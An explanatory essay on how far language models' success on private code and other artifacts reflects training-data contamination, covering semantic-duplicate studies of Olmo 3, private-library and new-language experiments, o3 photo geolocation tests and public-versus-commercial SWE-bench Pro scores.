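A search for matching tokens will usually miss the stranger's invoice function, which does the same job in a different style. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for this kind of similarity in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. A harder or more general problem can therefore count, as long as its solution covers the test item.

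The researchers searched for duplicates of two programming tests. MBPP consists of short Python exercises that an entry-level programmer could do, and CodeForces consists of competition problems. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. MBPP's solution works through a pile of unfinished lists. The researchers found a function in the training data that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two share little text, but anyone who understands one can solve the other exercise.

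To find such pairs, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They then compared each test item with every training text by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, this is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

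where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. The value is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction.

Two texts can be close in topic but pose different problems. For each test item, the researchers therefore took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each of the five training datasets and had a Gemini model judge them. A second Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

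The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled as the same task and at most 5.5% of those they labelled as different. It did worse when the test item was only a part or special case of the training item, missing 30% of such pairs for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they examined so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. The figures could also be too high, because with up to 500 candidates per problem, even a few wrong acceptances could give a problem a duplicate it does not have. This is hardly a concern for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates,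 but it makes the CodeForces figure less certain.

When the researchers tried several published filters for keeping test items out of training data, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

### How far the benefit spreads

A duplicate in the training data only matters if the model learns something from it. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned a small version of Olmo 3, giving the finished model extra training on duplicates of half the items in a test. They then scored it on that half, the other half and a related test.

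Besides MBPP, the researchers used two reasoning tests. MuSR contains murder mysteries that a program generates from a hidden tree of facts, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by telling a new story from the same or nearly the same tree. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who owns what. The researchers reworded those puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes.

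| Test (score before) | Extra training on | Items with duplicates | Other items | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR (66.0%) | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
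| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

After training on duplicates of some MuSR mysteries, the model gained about 20 points on those mysteries and just as much on the rest. It gained almost nothing on True Detective, a different set of mysteries. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on items of the same type but not on related tasks. Training on texts that only had embeddings close to MuSR's had little effect, so the duplicates seem to have taught the model more than texts on a similar topic would.

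ZebraLogic did not fit the pattern. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the score fell by more than eight points when the researchers applied all three kinds of change at once. They suspect that the altered puzzles differed too much from the originals. ZebraLogic was also a poor test for this purpose because Olmo 3's post-training data already contained exact copies of about half of its puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected that mistake.

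The MBPP results were odder. Exact copies helped with the copied exercises and did little for the rest. Varied solutions to the same exercises helped with both halves of MBPP and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, by nearly 12 points, more than the gain on MBPP itself. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the seven-point gain on the other MBPP exercises could be partly chance, but chance is less likely to explain the HumanEval gain.

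HumanEval, where the benefit carried over, was also the best of the three related tests. It was the only case where the two tests were truly alike and the model could do both reasonably well. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on True Detective before and after the extra training, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The experiments are therefore good evidence that duplicates help with other items of the same type, but much weaker evidence that they don't help with other types.

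In these experiments the model saw little besides duplicates, so the researchers also tried a more realistic mixture. From the MBPP search they estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given exercise. They applied that rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples. They then trained Olmo 3 and two models from the Qwen family on it. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries without duplicates than models trained on a clean set. (For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse.)

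The rate is less realistic than it sounds because it comes from beginners' exercises, which have an unusual number of similar versions. The researchers also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Few private tasks are likely to have that many public counterparts.

### Independent work with public relatives

*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026), an earlier draft of the same paper, points out that semantic duplicates can come from independent reinvention as well as from leaks. An owner can write a function without looking at anyone else's code, never show it to anyone, and still produce the equivalent of something public. Other people can also have the same idea, even if secrecy keeps them from copying the work.

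In-house code seems especially likely to resemble code that exists elsewhere. People who set competition problems presumably try to avoid old ones, yet most of the CodeForces problems had similar problems elsewhere. A programmer writing an invoice function has no reason to be original and usually has good reason to follow a conventional approach.

But the CodeForces and MBPP figures may be too high for private work. Both tests are public, and people discuss the problems, post new solutions to them and reword them as training material, so some of the duplicates probably derive from the tests themselves. A private function has no public versions derived from it, so it may well have fewer similar versions in public than an MBPP exercise of equal difficulty.

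Size also matters. A 50,000-line program is unlikely to have a semantic duplicate as a whole, even if most of its functions do. The new parts are the way the firm has combined those functions and a few peculiar rules. An agent may need to understand almost none of this to correct how the program reads dates, but to change when pallet refunds fall due, it has to understand the supplier's rule, find the other functions that rely on it and keep them consistent.

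Documents are similar, except that their wording is an even worse guide to whether similar ones exist elsewhere. Gabel and Su expected almost any sentence in a technical paper to be the first use of those words in that order. A landlord's private lease may therefore consist largely of sentences nobody has written before, yet each clause may have the same meaning as clauses in thousands of public leases. If a model explains the lease correctly, the unique wording doesn't show that the model had to handle an unfamiliar agreement.

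### When a relative is enough

Success on familiar work still has value. Spiesberger and colleagues call even shallow gains "generalization" because those gains reached items that had no duplicates in the extra training. Adapting a public invoice function for a particular firm, which is the kind of work programmers are paid to do, requires a model to recognise that the two jobs match, translate between different names and data formats, and avoid breaking the surrounding code.

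Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the broader objection that developers may not need models that can handle tasks unlike any in their training data if they can add all common tasks to that data. Shallow generalization would then be enough for most of what people want. The researchers accept this point but say that people should acknowledge it openly when they report scores. They add that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not be equivalent in practice to handling something new.

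Whether a test should include code that has similar copies elsewhere depends on what the tool is for, as Allamanis argued about older models. Autocompletion that works only on code the tool has seen is of little use to someone typing new code, since programmers paste old code instead of retyping it. Someone restoring readable names to scrambled programs will often encounter copies of well-known libraries, so a fair test of that tool should include copies.

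The firm that measured 82% can rely on that figure if next year's jobs will be like this year's. If it excluded every job similar to public work, it would underrate the model. But if the firm is about to enter a business with unusual rules, or if someone wants to cite its result as evidence about novel work, the relevant figure is the 30% from the unfamiliar jobs. The firm can calculate that figure only if it knows which jobs were unfamiliar.

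### Searching when the training data is closed

Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data because its developers had published it. Most owners of private artifacts test commercial models, whose training data they can't search, so they have to search public material instead.

The easiest step is to set aside third-party code, such as bundled libraries, and generated files. Allamanis released a free tool that finds near-duplicate files in C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. It collects the names and constants in two files and calculates their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct names and constants found in both files divided by the number found in either. If two files contain 50 distinct names and constants and share 45 of them, the similarity is 0.9. The tool reports a duplicate when this similarity exceeds 0.8 and a second version, which counts repetitions,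 exceeds 0.7. An owner can run it locally on the project and downloaded public code.

To find semantic duplicates, the owner can describe each remaining task in general terms, such as "extract the fields from an invoice and check the total", and look for matches on code-hosting sites and in package directories, forums and tutorials. Searching by description also keeps the code private. Pasting the function into a search engine or chatbot would create the exposure the owner is trying to rule out.

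Large archives of source code are not always easy to search. Máj reported in 2023 that people could query Software Heritage, one of the biggest, only by details such as a project's name, address or tags. An owner with some technical skill can instead repeat the embedding search on an open training collection such as Olmo 3's, which probably overlaps with what commercial developers use. Either way, someone then has to read each candidate and judge whether solving it would be enough to solve the private task.

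A search for duplicates needs to look well beyond the closest match. The top-ranked text was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, while 75.9% had one somewhere in the top 100. Someone who checked only the first result would have found no duplicate for more than 60% of the problems that had one.

Finding a close match for a private artifact proves that a public equivalent exists, although not that the model trained on it. Finding none is much weaker evidence that no equivalent exists, partly because outsiders can't search much of the training data. This includes the text and practice tasks that developers generate for their models, sometimes by methods that deliberately produce many versions of the same item. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training data to contain more semantic duplicates than they found in Olmo 3's.

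The search can also miss similar material that is openly available. A match may be in another language, inside a much larger program, or in a forum answer that never uses the word "invoice", and embeddings may rank it too low for anybody to look at. The judge in the Olmo 3 study missed almost a third of the CodeForces pairs in which the private task's counterpart was only one part of a bigger problem. In-house code is likely to have counterparts of this kind.

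Owners can roughly gauge how good their search is by testing it on tasks that certainly have similar public examples, such as the part of the invoice function that reads dates. If the search misses those examples, then finding nothing similar to the pallet refunds is very weak evidence that nothing similar is public.

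## How much did the user's own material and guidance supply?

Even if nothing public resembles the pallet refunds, an agent that changes them correctly may have found everything it needed in the firm's existing code, its tests and the request.

Three abilities can contribute to such a success. The model may know the artifact from training, learn about it by reading files and documentation during the task, or apply a general skill, such as tracing a bug, that works on almost any program.

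Suppose the firm has an in-house library with a function `settle`, and `settle(batch, mode=3)` holds back a refund while the customer has a complaint open. The agent can't work out what mode 3 does from general skill alone, because the firm chose the number arbitrarily. If the library is truly private and the agent uses mode 3 correctly, it almost certainly learned what the mode does from the files. The agent may need only general skill to write the code around that call.

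An anecdote about private code can therefore show that an agent learned something from context and combined it with general skill. It can't show how much each contributed, because the owner usually saw only one run, with everything supplied. It also doesn't show that the model had no prior knowledge of the library, which someone would have to test by giving it the task without the files.

### How an agent picks up an unfamiliar library

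The agent might first search the project for `settle` and find a few places where the firm's programmers have already called it. It reads the documentation, copies the most similar call and runs the program. If it gets an error about a missing `period` argument, it looks up the function's definition, adds the argument and runs the program again. A failing test might then show that the refund comes out a month early.

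The agent has to repeat this process in each new session unless it saved notes. Willison, who credits the process for agents' success with private libraries, also points out that some software projects now publish official "skills", which are instructions that help coding agents use the projects' tools. An owner who installs one gives the agent written guidance.

### Private and renamed libraries

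In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure what documentation adds. They wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a Python library so new that GitHub had no code using it. They also made two pseudo-private libraries by renaming the functions of popular ones. Pandas, which handles tables of data, became "Monkey", and its `isin` function became `iscontain`. The problems stayed the same, so any drop in the score had to come from the new names.

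The largest model tested was Codex, an early OpenAI model, not today's coding agent of the same name. It solved 18.9% of the Pandas problems on a single attempt, and 1.5% of the same problems with the new names.

The researchers then added documentation for exactly the functions that the correct solution used. Codex's score rose from 7.2% to 25.0% on TorchData, but only from 1.5% to 3.6% on Monkey. Each entry gave only the function's name, its inputs and one sentence about what it did. Some of the new names may also have been misleading. For example, `drop` became `sip`.

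Telling a model which functions it needs is a large hint, and the study tested a realistic form of this help. Three volunteers who knew Python, but not these libraries, looked at five suggested functions for each problem and picked the ones that seemed relevant. A small model that the researchers had trained to use documentation solved 10.3% of the TorchData problems when given all five suggestions and 15.6% when given the volunteers' choices. A user who names the right file in a request gives the same kind of help.

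*Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* cites this 2022 study for a 37–57% drop on unseen or private code, but the study's text doesn't give that range. Codex's score on the renamed problems fell by 17 percentage points, or 92% of its original score, and both numbers are outside the range. The lower end matches the result of a smaller model, CodeGen, which solved 46.0% of the Pandas problems at least once in 100 attempts and 8.9% of the Monkey problems, a fall of 37 points. The range may therefore be in percentage points, in which case the relative drop would be much larger.

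The figure describes models from 2022 that had no documentation to consult and could not run code, so it is hardly evidence against what Willison saw agents do in 2026.

*Unseen-Codebases* also includes newer results from four public projects that began after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 9.1% of the tasks with nothing supplied and 21.4% when the researchers added similar pieces of code from the project. GPT-5.1 rose from 5.9% to 13.0%. A much smaller model solved 38.5% after the researchers trained it on each project's source code and on exercises they generated from that code. Training on a project helped more in these tests than seeing fragments of it, though none of the models could explore the project or run anything.

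### A new language, with and without the manual

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, did let the models run code. They translated 155 problems from the HumanEval exercises into Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language first released in June 2024, so the algorithms were familiar and only the language was new. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

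| What the model had | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| Documentation from one search | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Documentation from up to five searches | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Documentation it could browse, plus running and testing code | 63.2% | 73.6% | 81.9% |

DeepSeek and Qwen owed nearly all of their success to what the researchers supplied. Claude, however, solved almost half of the problems without help, so it must have learned a fair amount of Cangjie in training, even though the researchers chose the language because so little public code exists in it. A reader who saw only the 81.9% would probably have given the manual most of the credit.

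Running code mattered about as much as reading did. Without the tools for running and testing, Qwen fell from 73.6% to 53.6%, and it fell by the same amount when it lost the tool for searching the documentation by meaning. One of the testing tools reported whether a complete solution passed a set of public tests, so the agent was also getting its work marked. (Shen and colleagues used separate, hidden tests for the final score.)

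Another task in the study shows how much a user can supply without attaching documentation. The researchers gave the models 32 Cangjie programs, each with one bug, and asked for a repair. Given only the broken programs, DeepSeek fixed 56.3%, although it could write almost no Cangjie from scratch. Fixing one bug is easier than writing a program, but each broken program also gave the model an example of mostly correct Cangjie. Most requests about private code provide a similar example because they include the code itself.

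The contrast is more extreme for the rarer languages from the opening section. One of them, Whitespace, ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. GPT-5.4 solved none of the 80 Whitespace problems in Sharma and Chopra's test, even with the documentation. It solved all 80 in the full harness that Sharma and colleagues used. The problems and the model were the same, so the longer working session apparently explains the difference.

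Sharma and colleagues also tested what kind of help weaker agents can use. They gave three weaker agents a written description of the strongest agents' strategy, which was to write Python programs that generate Brainfuck. In another condition, they added a small library of helper code, which was drawn mostly from Claude Opus 4.6's sessions and contained no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

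| Agent | No extra help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Opus 4.6 had solved 64 problems without help, and Sonnet matched that score with the helper code. A private codebase can improve an agent's results in the same way. If the firm's programmers have already written well-designed functions for the hard parts of invoicing, the agent may only need to combine them to build a new feature, and the result will reflect the programmers' skill as well as the model's. But existing code doesn't fully explain an agent's success, because the same helper code did almost nothing for Haiku, which couldn't use it.

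### One grammar book

Researchers have run a similar experiment with Kalamang, a recently documented human language with very little written material. In 2024, the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book tested how well models could translate Kalamang when given a 500-page grammar of it. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading a book about it.

The grammar contains explanations and more than a thousand example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the examples and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in various combinations. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how closely the letters and words of a translation match those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

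| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book's text, but they added almost nothing once the model had the examples. With five example sentences in the prompt, Gemini scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang, higher than it did with the whole book. A small translation model that the researchers trained on the example sentences came within 0.2 points of Gemini's whole-book score for translation into Kalamang. Gemini seems to have relied mostly on the translated sentences and hardly used the grammar explanations as a student would.

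Aycock and colleagues report no evidence that such models can make effective use of grammatical explanations for translation. That may be slightly too strong, since the explanations alone roughly doubled the score, perhaps because they mention Kalamang words. The model also dates from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of explanations.

Software documentation is a similar mixture. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical entry into the function's name, inputs and outputs, description, parameters, related functions and working examples. If code is like Kalamang in this respect, the firm's existing calls to `settle` could help an agent more than the manual's description of it. An owner who tests the agent by removing only the manual may therefore leave the more useful help in place.

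### Help that the user doesn't notice

Owners usually know which documents they attached. They are less likely to count other help they gave, such as a file name that almost reveals the cause of a bug (`refund_fails_when_complaint_open.py`) or two wrong approaches they ruled out earlier in a long conversation. Some chat products also store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so a model may have information that the user never typed into the current one.

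Corrections are easy to overlook too. A user who replies "no, still wrong" until the answer is right is checking the model's work, even without saying what was wrong. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* reports that Codex, given the right documentation, solved 25.0% of the TorchData problems on one attempt and 51.3% at least once in ten. A user who could recognise a correct answer and allowed ten attempts would therefore have seen it succeed about twice as often. Those attempts were independent, so a user who explains the mistake each time gives more help than these figures reflect.

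A photograph file can give a model information that isn't visible in the picture. Cameras store EXIF metadata in image files, often including the coordinates where someone took the picture. In 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's o3 model had named the exact California beach in one of her photographs. Commenters suspected that o3 had read the metadata, remembered where she lived from earlier conversations or traced her internet address.

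Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how the writer Scott Alexander then tested o3 on pictures he chose. (GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken.) The first picture was from Google Street View, and the rest were old personal photographs that had never been online. He pasted a screenshot of each into a drawing program and saved it again to remove the metadata. He also flipped the images horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View. All but one were taken more than a thousand miles from where he lived.

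o3's most impressive result was for a picture of rocks on a Himalayan trail, with the flag of an imaginary country planted among them. It correctly placed the picture just north-east of Gorak Shep in Nepal, to within 8 kilometres. For a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, it named the correct region and then a point about 110 miles from the true location. It got a college dorm room and a patch of lawn wrong, and it guessed that his old house in Michigan was in Minnesota.

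The last of the main pictures was a brown rectangle cut from a photograph of the Mekong River. o3 guessed the Ganges first and ranked the Mekong fourth. It mentioned in its reasoning that dams had recently made the Mekong less brown, so Alexander tried again in a new window and added that the picture was from 2008. This time o3 ranked the Mekong first, although its exact location was still more than a thousand miles off. The date, which a user might mention without thinking, had apparently led o3 to the right river. But the answer could also have changed by chance in a single rerun, and Alexander said he couldn't prove that the two windows shared no information.

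Alexander also gave o3 a long prompt that Piper had written. It set out a step-by-step procedure, warned o3 about its usual mistakes and told it that none of the pictures showed the user's home town. Piper said the prompt improved the results markedly.

### Objections to the photograph test

Alexander collected several objections from readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader argued that the flag revealed the Nepal picture's location, because the area around Mount Everest is the obvious place to plant a flag and photograph it. Alexander doubted this because o3's reasoning was about the trail, not the base camp. He then tried other pictures of bare mountainsides. o3 recognised Mount Fuji, but it needed the full photograph and three guesses for Mount Olympus.

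Another reader tested ten personal photographs with the same prompt. Four guesses were within about 3 kilometres, including a resort in Costa Rica that o3 named after a follow-up question. The other six were off by 230 to 10,500 kilometres. The reader noticed that the accurate guesses were mostly of tourist destinations, which Alexander thought was the best rule of thumb anyone had offered. This fits the distinction between a private artifact and similar public material, since thousands of people have published pictures of the trail in Alexander's unpublished photograph.

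Daniel Kang, another commenter, suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr, because they are hard to do and easy to check. Alexander found this plausible, but pointed to a benchmark where models that had probably received less of this training did almost as well. If Kang was right, o3 was applying a trained skill to new pictures, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would do at a task it hadn't been trained for.

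There is better evidence against the suspicion about metadata. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, gave o3 images with false coordinates in the metadata and reminded it to read them. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3's response identified the mismatch between the coordinates, which pointed to suburban Bangkok, and the picture, which showed coffee country in the Andes. Web search was a more serious problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that Patterson thought search had probably helped in a round set in Austria, where o3 mentioned a website that named the town. He added that o3 was still very capable in the rounds without search.

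### Separating the explanations

Patterson suspected that the coordinates were supplying the help, so he gave a false set and checked whether the answer changed to match. He learned more from this one test than he could have from many ordinary successes. An owner of private code can run a similar test by giving the agent the same task in three versions.

In the first version, the agent gets the request and any names needed to understand it, but no documentation, examples or surrounding code. In the second, it gets all the usual material. In the third, it gets the same material after the owner has renamed the functions, files and products throughout the code, documentation and tests. Each run needs a new session, with web search and stored memory switched off and no corrections along the way.

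| Without the material | With the material | With names altered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | General skill is enough, or the model knows the solution well enough to recognise it under other names |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The model recalls something tied to the original names |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent learns what it needs from the material |
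| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The agent needs both the material and clues in the original names |

The results will rarely be this clean, so the owner should run each version several times and compare success rates. Claude's Cangjie scores show a typical mixture of some knowledge from training and a further gain from the manual. The owner should also grade rules specific to the firm separately from ordinary code. An agent can write a sensible date check without any documentation, but if it correctly uses `mode=3` without the files, the library may not be as private as the owner thinks.

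Altering names can remove information that would help any reader. If the owner replaces `hold_for_complaint` with `f17`, the agent loses a useful explanation as well as a possible cue for recall, and a drop in the score could come from either loss. A replacement such as `pause_for_dispute` keeps the meaning, but a model that learned from a semantic duplicate would probably still recognise the method.

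The owner can deal with this by changing a rule as well. Suppose the owner alters the documentation, code and tests so that the supplier refunds pallet deposits after three invoices instead of two. An agent that works from the material will write code that waits for three. If its code still waits for two, the agent is getting the rule from somewhere else.

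## Do models do worse on private code than on public code?

A model that relies heavily on memorised public code should do worse on unpublished code, so researchers have compared scores on the two. Models usually score lower on private code. But public and private projects differ in many ways besides whether the model was trained on them, so the gap is hard to interpret.

### C# and C++ at Microsoft

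In *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, Code-Davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on functions from popular GitHub projects and on unpublished functions from Microsoft. They took the private code from the company's largest codebases and checked by hand that Microsoft had never released it. Both models are several generations old and could not explore a project or run code in this test, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

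The researchers tested the models on four tasks in C# and C++, the main languages at Microsoft: predicting the next token of a function, predicting a whole line, describing what a function does, and writing a function from a description. The table shows the scores of Code-Davinci-002, the stronger model. The scores in the last two rows are automatic measures, from 0 to 100, of how closely the output matches a programmer's version.

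| Task | C# public | C# private | C++ public | C++ private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (% correct) | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Next line (% exactly right) | 24.5 | 25.1 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| Describing a function | 21.2 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 16.7 |
| Writing a function | 30.2 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 15.3 |

In C++ the model did worse on private code at everything. In C# it did worse only at writing functions.

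Part of the C++ gap in the last two rows may come from the worked examples in the prompts. The researchers put four in each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the function the model was given. They had 142,195 public C++ examples to choose from but only 6,643 private ones, so the public functions probably got better matches. With randomly chosen examples, the scores for describing C++ functions were much closer, at 15.7 and 13.1.

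The private C# and the private C++ were both unpublished, yet the model completed the private C# as well as it completed public C#. If it had been completing public C# largely from memory, its score should have dropped on the private code. So being unseen doesn't by itself produce a gap, and the private C++ was apparently also a different kind of code from the public C++.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for that difference and found it mainly in the model's accuracy on names that programmers choose. Code-Davinci-002's accuracy on names fell from 59.0% in public C++ to 46.2% in private C++, while its accuracy on everything else fell from 79.8% to 73.9%. Neither changed much in C#. Names in the private C++ were also longer.

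Microsoft's private C++ functions were also more similar to each other than to public code. When the researchers searched a pool of public and private code for examples similar to a private C++ function, 33% of the results were private, although private code made up about 4% of the pool. For C#, private code made up 21% of the results and 16% of the pool.

The paper's abstract attributes the C++ gap to names, but its discussion section describes the causes as inconclusive. The age of the code or the habits of particular teams could explain the odd names. Today, an agent that can search the project for the right name might avoid much of this problem.

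### SWE-bench Pro's public and private tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compares how well agents do on public and private code. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and has 1,865 tasks built from real changes to 41 software projects. As in SWE-bench Verified, an agent works from a written description and has to pass hidden tests, but here it also gets a list of requirements. On average, the original programmers changed 107 lines in four files for each task.

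| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private codebases | Scores only |

According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks (23.3% in the paper) and 14.9% of the commercial ones at launch. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Three other models in the paper also did worse on the commercial set. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest drop among the three, from 17.6% to 9.1%.

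### How large a gap could chance produce?

Each score is a proportion from a limited number of tasks, so another selection of tasks would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. For a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ from *n*₁ tasks and *p*₂ from *n*₂ tasks, it is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

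For GPT-5 this gives

√( 0.231 × 0.769/731 + 0.149 × 0.851/276 ) ≈ 0.0265,

or 2.65 percentage points. GPT-5's gap of 8.2 points is therefore about 3.1 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce if the two sets were equally hard for it. Opus 4.1's gap of 4.9 points is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two.

This formula and the error margins on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page both treat every task as an independent trial. But tasks from the same repository have a lot in common. If an agent can't work out how one project runs its tests, it may fail dozens of tasks for that reason. Deng and colleagues found public repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the tasks, and others where some models solved more than half.

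The public set has only 11 repositories, averaging about 66 tasks each, so each one has a large effect on a model's public score. If Scale had replaced a repository of that size where a model solves 20% of the tasks with one where it solves 50%, the model's score would have risen by 2.7 points.

Statisticians usually allow for this with a correction called the design effect. If each repository supplies *m* tasks, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of

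1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within one repository are. It is 0 if tasks from the same repository are no more alike than other tasks, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

Scale doesn't report a value for *ρ*, but even a small one would make the gaps less certain. If *ρ* were 0.05, GPT-5's success rates would typically differ between public repositories by about 9 points, and the factor would be 4.3 for the public set and 1.7 for the commercial set. The 731 public tasks would then carry only as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the 276 commercial tasks as much as about 160. GPT-5's gap would shrink to 1.9 standard errors and Opus 4.1's to 1.1.

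The correction matters most for conclusions about private code in general. The relevant sample is the 18 private projects Scale sampled from, because 15 tasks from one project provide much less information about private code than tasks from 15 more projects would. All five models did worse on the commercial set, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all attempted the same tasks.

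### Has the gap persisted?

It has, at least for the models Scale has tested on both sets. The newest private scores available come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells services for coding agents. Morph copied the scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. Four recent models ran in the same harness on both sets, and the table compares their scores with the two launch results.

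| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) | Standard errors, independent tasks | Standard errors, *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (launch) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (launch) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
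| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The gap between public and commercial scores remains in percentage points, but it is smaller relative to the scores. GPT-5 lost 35% of its public score on the commercial tasks, and GPT-5.4 lost 27%. The two Opus models lost 22% and 9%.

Opus 4.6 scored 29 percentage points higher than Opus 4.1 on both the public tasks and the commercial tasks, which use private code. Scale changed its harness in between, so not all of the gain is due to the models. But memorised solutions to the public tasks can't explain the gain on the commercial ones.

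Some comparisons on Morph's page exaggerate the gap. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lists a public score of 42.7% next to a commercial score of 9.1%. The public score is from a later run in which Scale removed the cost limit and allowed the agent 250 turns. The commercial score is from launch, and in the launch paper the model solved 17.6% of the same public tasks. Most of the apparent 34-point drop therefore comes from the different test conditions.

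The newest models have no private scores. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.9% of the public tasks in Anthropic's own test, according to Morph, but it wasn't on Scale's commercial leaderboard. Future comparisons may also be harder to interpret, because Scale released a revised public set of 642 checked tasks in September, and the tasks in the old commercial set are unchecked.

### What else could lower a private score?

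Scale has given two explanations for the gap. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of commercial codebases, while Scale Labs calls the private score a more realistic measure of generalization. Many readers will take the second explanation to mean that models had memorised some of the public code, which did not help them on the private tasks.

That interpretation conflicts with how Scale designed the public set. Scale used only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms. It expected these licences to deter AI developers from training on the code. Memorisation can explain much of the gap only if the licences failed to do so, which would make the public set less resistant to contamination than Scale intended.

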